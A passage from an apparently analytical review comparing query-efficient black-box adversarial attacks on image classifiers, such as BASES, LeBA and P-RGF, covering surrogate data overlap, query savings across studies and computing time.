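The comparison with TREMBA also gave BASES more surrogates: 20, against the four used to train TREMBA's generator. The target classes differed too, because TREMBA needs a separate generator for each one. Cai and colleagues tested TREMBA on six classes for which trained generators existed, and tested BASES on the classes assigned in the dataset.

In *SoK*, giving the Square Attack the same surrogates as ODS-RGF reversed their ranking. An adaptive attack likewise needs to be compared with an attack that uses the same surrogates without updating them.

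Surrogates that share training data with the target create a different problem, because they give the attacker useful information about the target before any queries are sent. *SoK* classifies attacks by whether the attacker's data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the target's. All the attacks it lists that use queries to refine pretrained surrogates have complete overlap. Suya and colleagues cite work in which removing the overlap greatly reduced attack success, and argue that partial or no overlap is more realistic for an attacker. *BlackboxBench* also holds the training data constant when it compares architectures.

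Updating could be more or less valuable when the surrogate and target share less training data. The surrogate then has more to learn from the target, but it may also need far more queries to learn it. LeBA's saving of 31.7 queries could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for that setting.

The same attack can save very different numbers of queries in different studies. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, P-RGF's surrogate saved 408 queries per success on ResNet-50 and 418 on VGG-16. Yang and colleagues reran the official code and found savings of 1,111 on ResNet-50 and 138 on VGG-16. They resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels, which may explain part of the difference. The break-even formula divides by this saving, so recovering the same number of dedicated queries would take about three times as many images in one study as in the other.

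The choice of images seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that averages and rankings were stable across them. But results for individual images varied widely, so an attacker with ten images can't expect the published saving.

### Queries and computing time

An attack that uses fewer queries may still take longer to run. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues compared a hard-label attack based on Bayesian optimisation with RayS, a simpler search. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same computing time. Bayesian attacks slow down as they collect answers because they store and process the similarities between all earlier queries. This is a reason to use P-BO only when the query limit is low.

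Using fewer surrogates cuts the 18 seconds that BASES needs to prepare a query to about 9.6 seconds with ten models and 2.4 with four, on a graphics card from 2018. That time is worth spending when each query is expensive or risks detection, but not when the attacker has an encrypted copy of the target on their own hardware and can query it without limit, a case *SoK* describes.

### "Very slight improvements"

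Cai and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on query feedback gives "very slight improvements", citing the hybrid batch attack, LeBA and the Simulator Attack but giving no figures. This describes the hybrid batch attack poorly. With AutoZOOM, retraining cut queries by 31% on the ordinary MNIST target but raised them by 66% on the CIFAR-10 target.

LeBA's gains were moderate. On new images it saved between 2% and 17% of queries, depending on the target. Yang and colleagues also tested three defended versions of Inception-V3. Learning reduced the average number of queries by about 16% on each, from 325 to 273 with JPEG compression, from 408 to 344 with the denoiser and from 423 to 355 with adversarial training. They ran every attack three times, and with failures included, every LeBA run beat every run with a static surrogate. "Very slight" fairly describes the 2.4 queries saved on VGG-16, but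 not the savings on the defended models.

The remark makes more sense for an attacker with BASES's resources. With 20 surrogates trained on the target's own dataset, its untargeted attacks averaged 1.2 queries. Every attack needs at least one query, so better surrogates could save at most 0.2 queries per success. Recovering 5,000 dedicated queries would therefore take at least 25,000 images. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, better surrogates could save at most 2.0 queries per success, so recovering the same number would take at least 2,500 images.

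These limits don't account for failed attacks, where a better surrogate could help much more. BASES failed on 4.1% of images against VGG-19. The experiments on LeBA and BASES don't show whether fine-tuning a large ensemble would make the attack succeed on those images.
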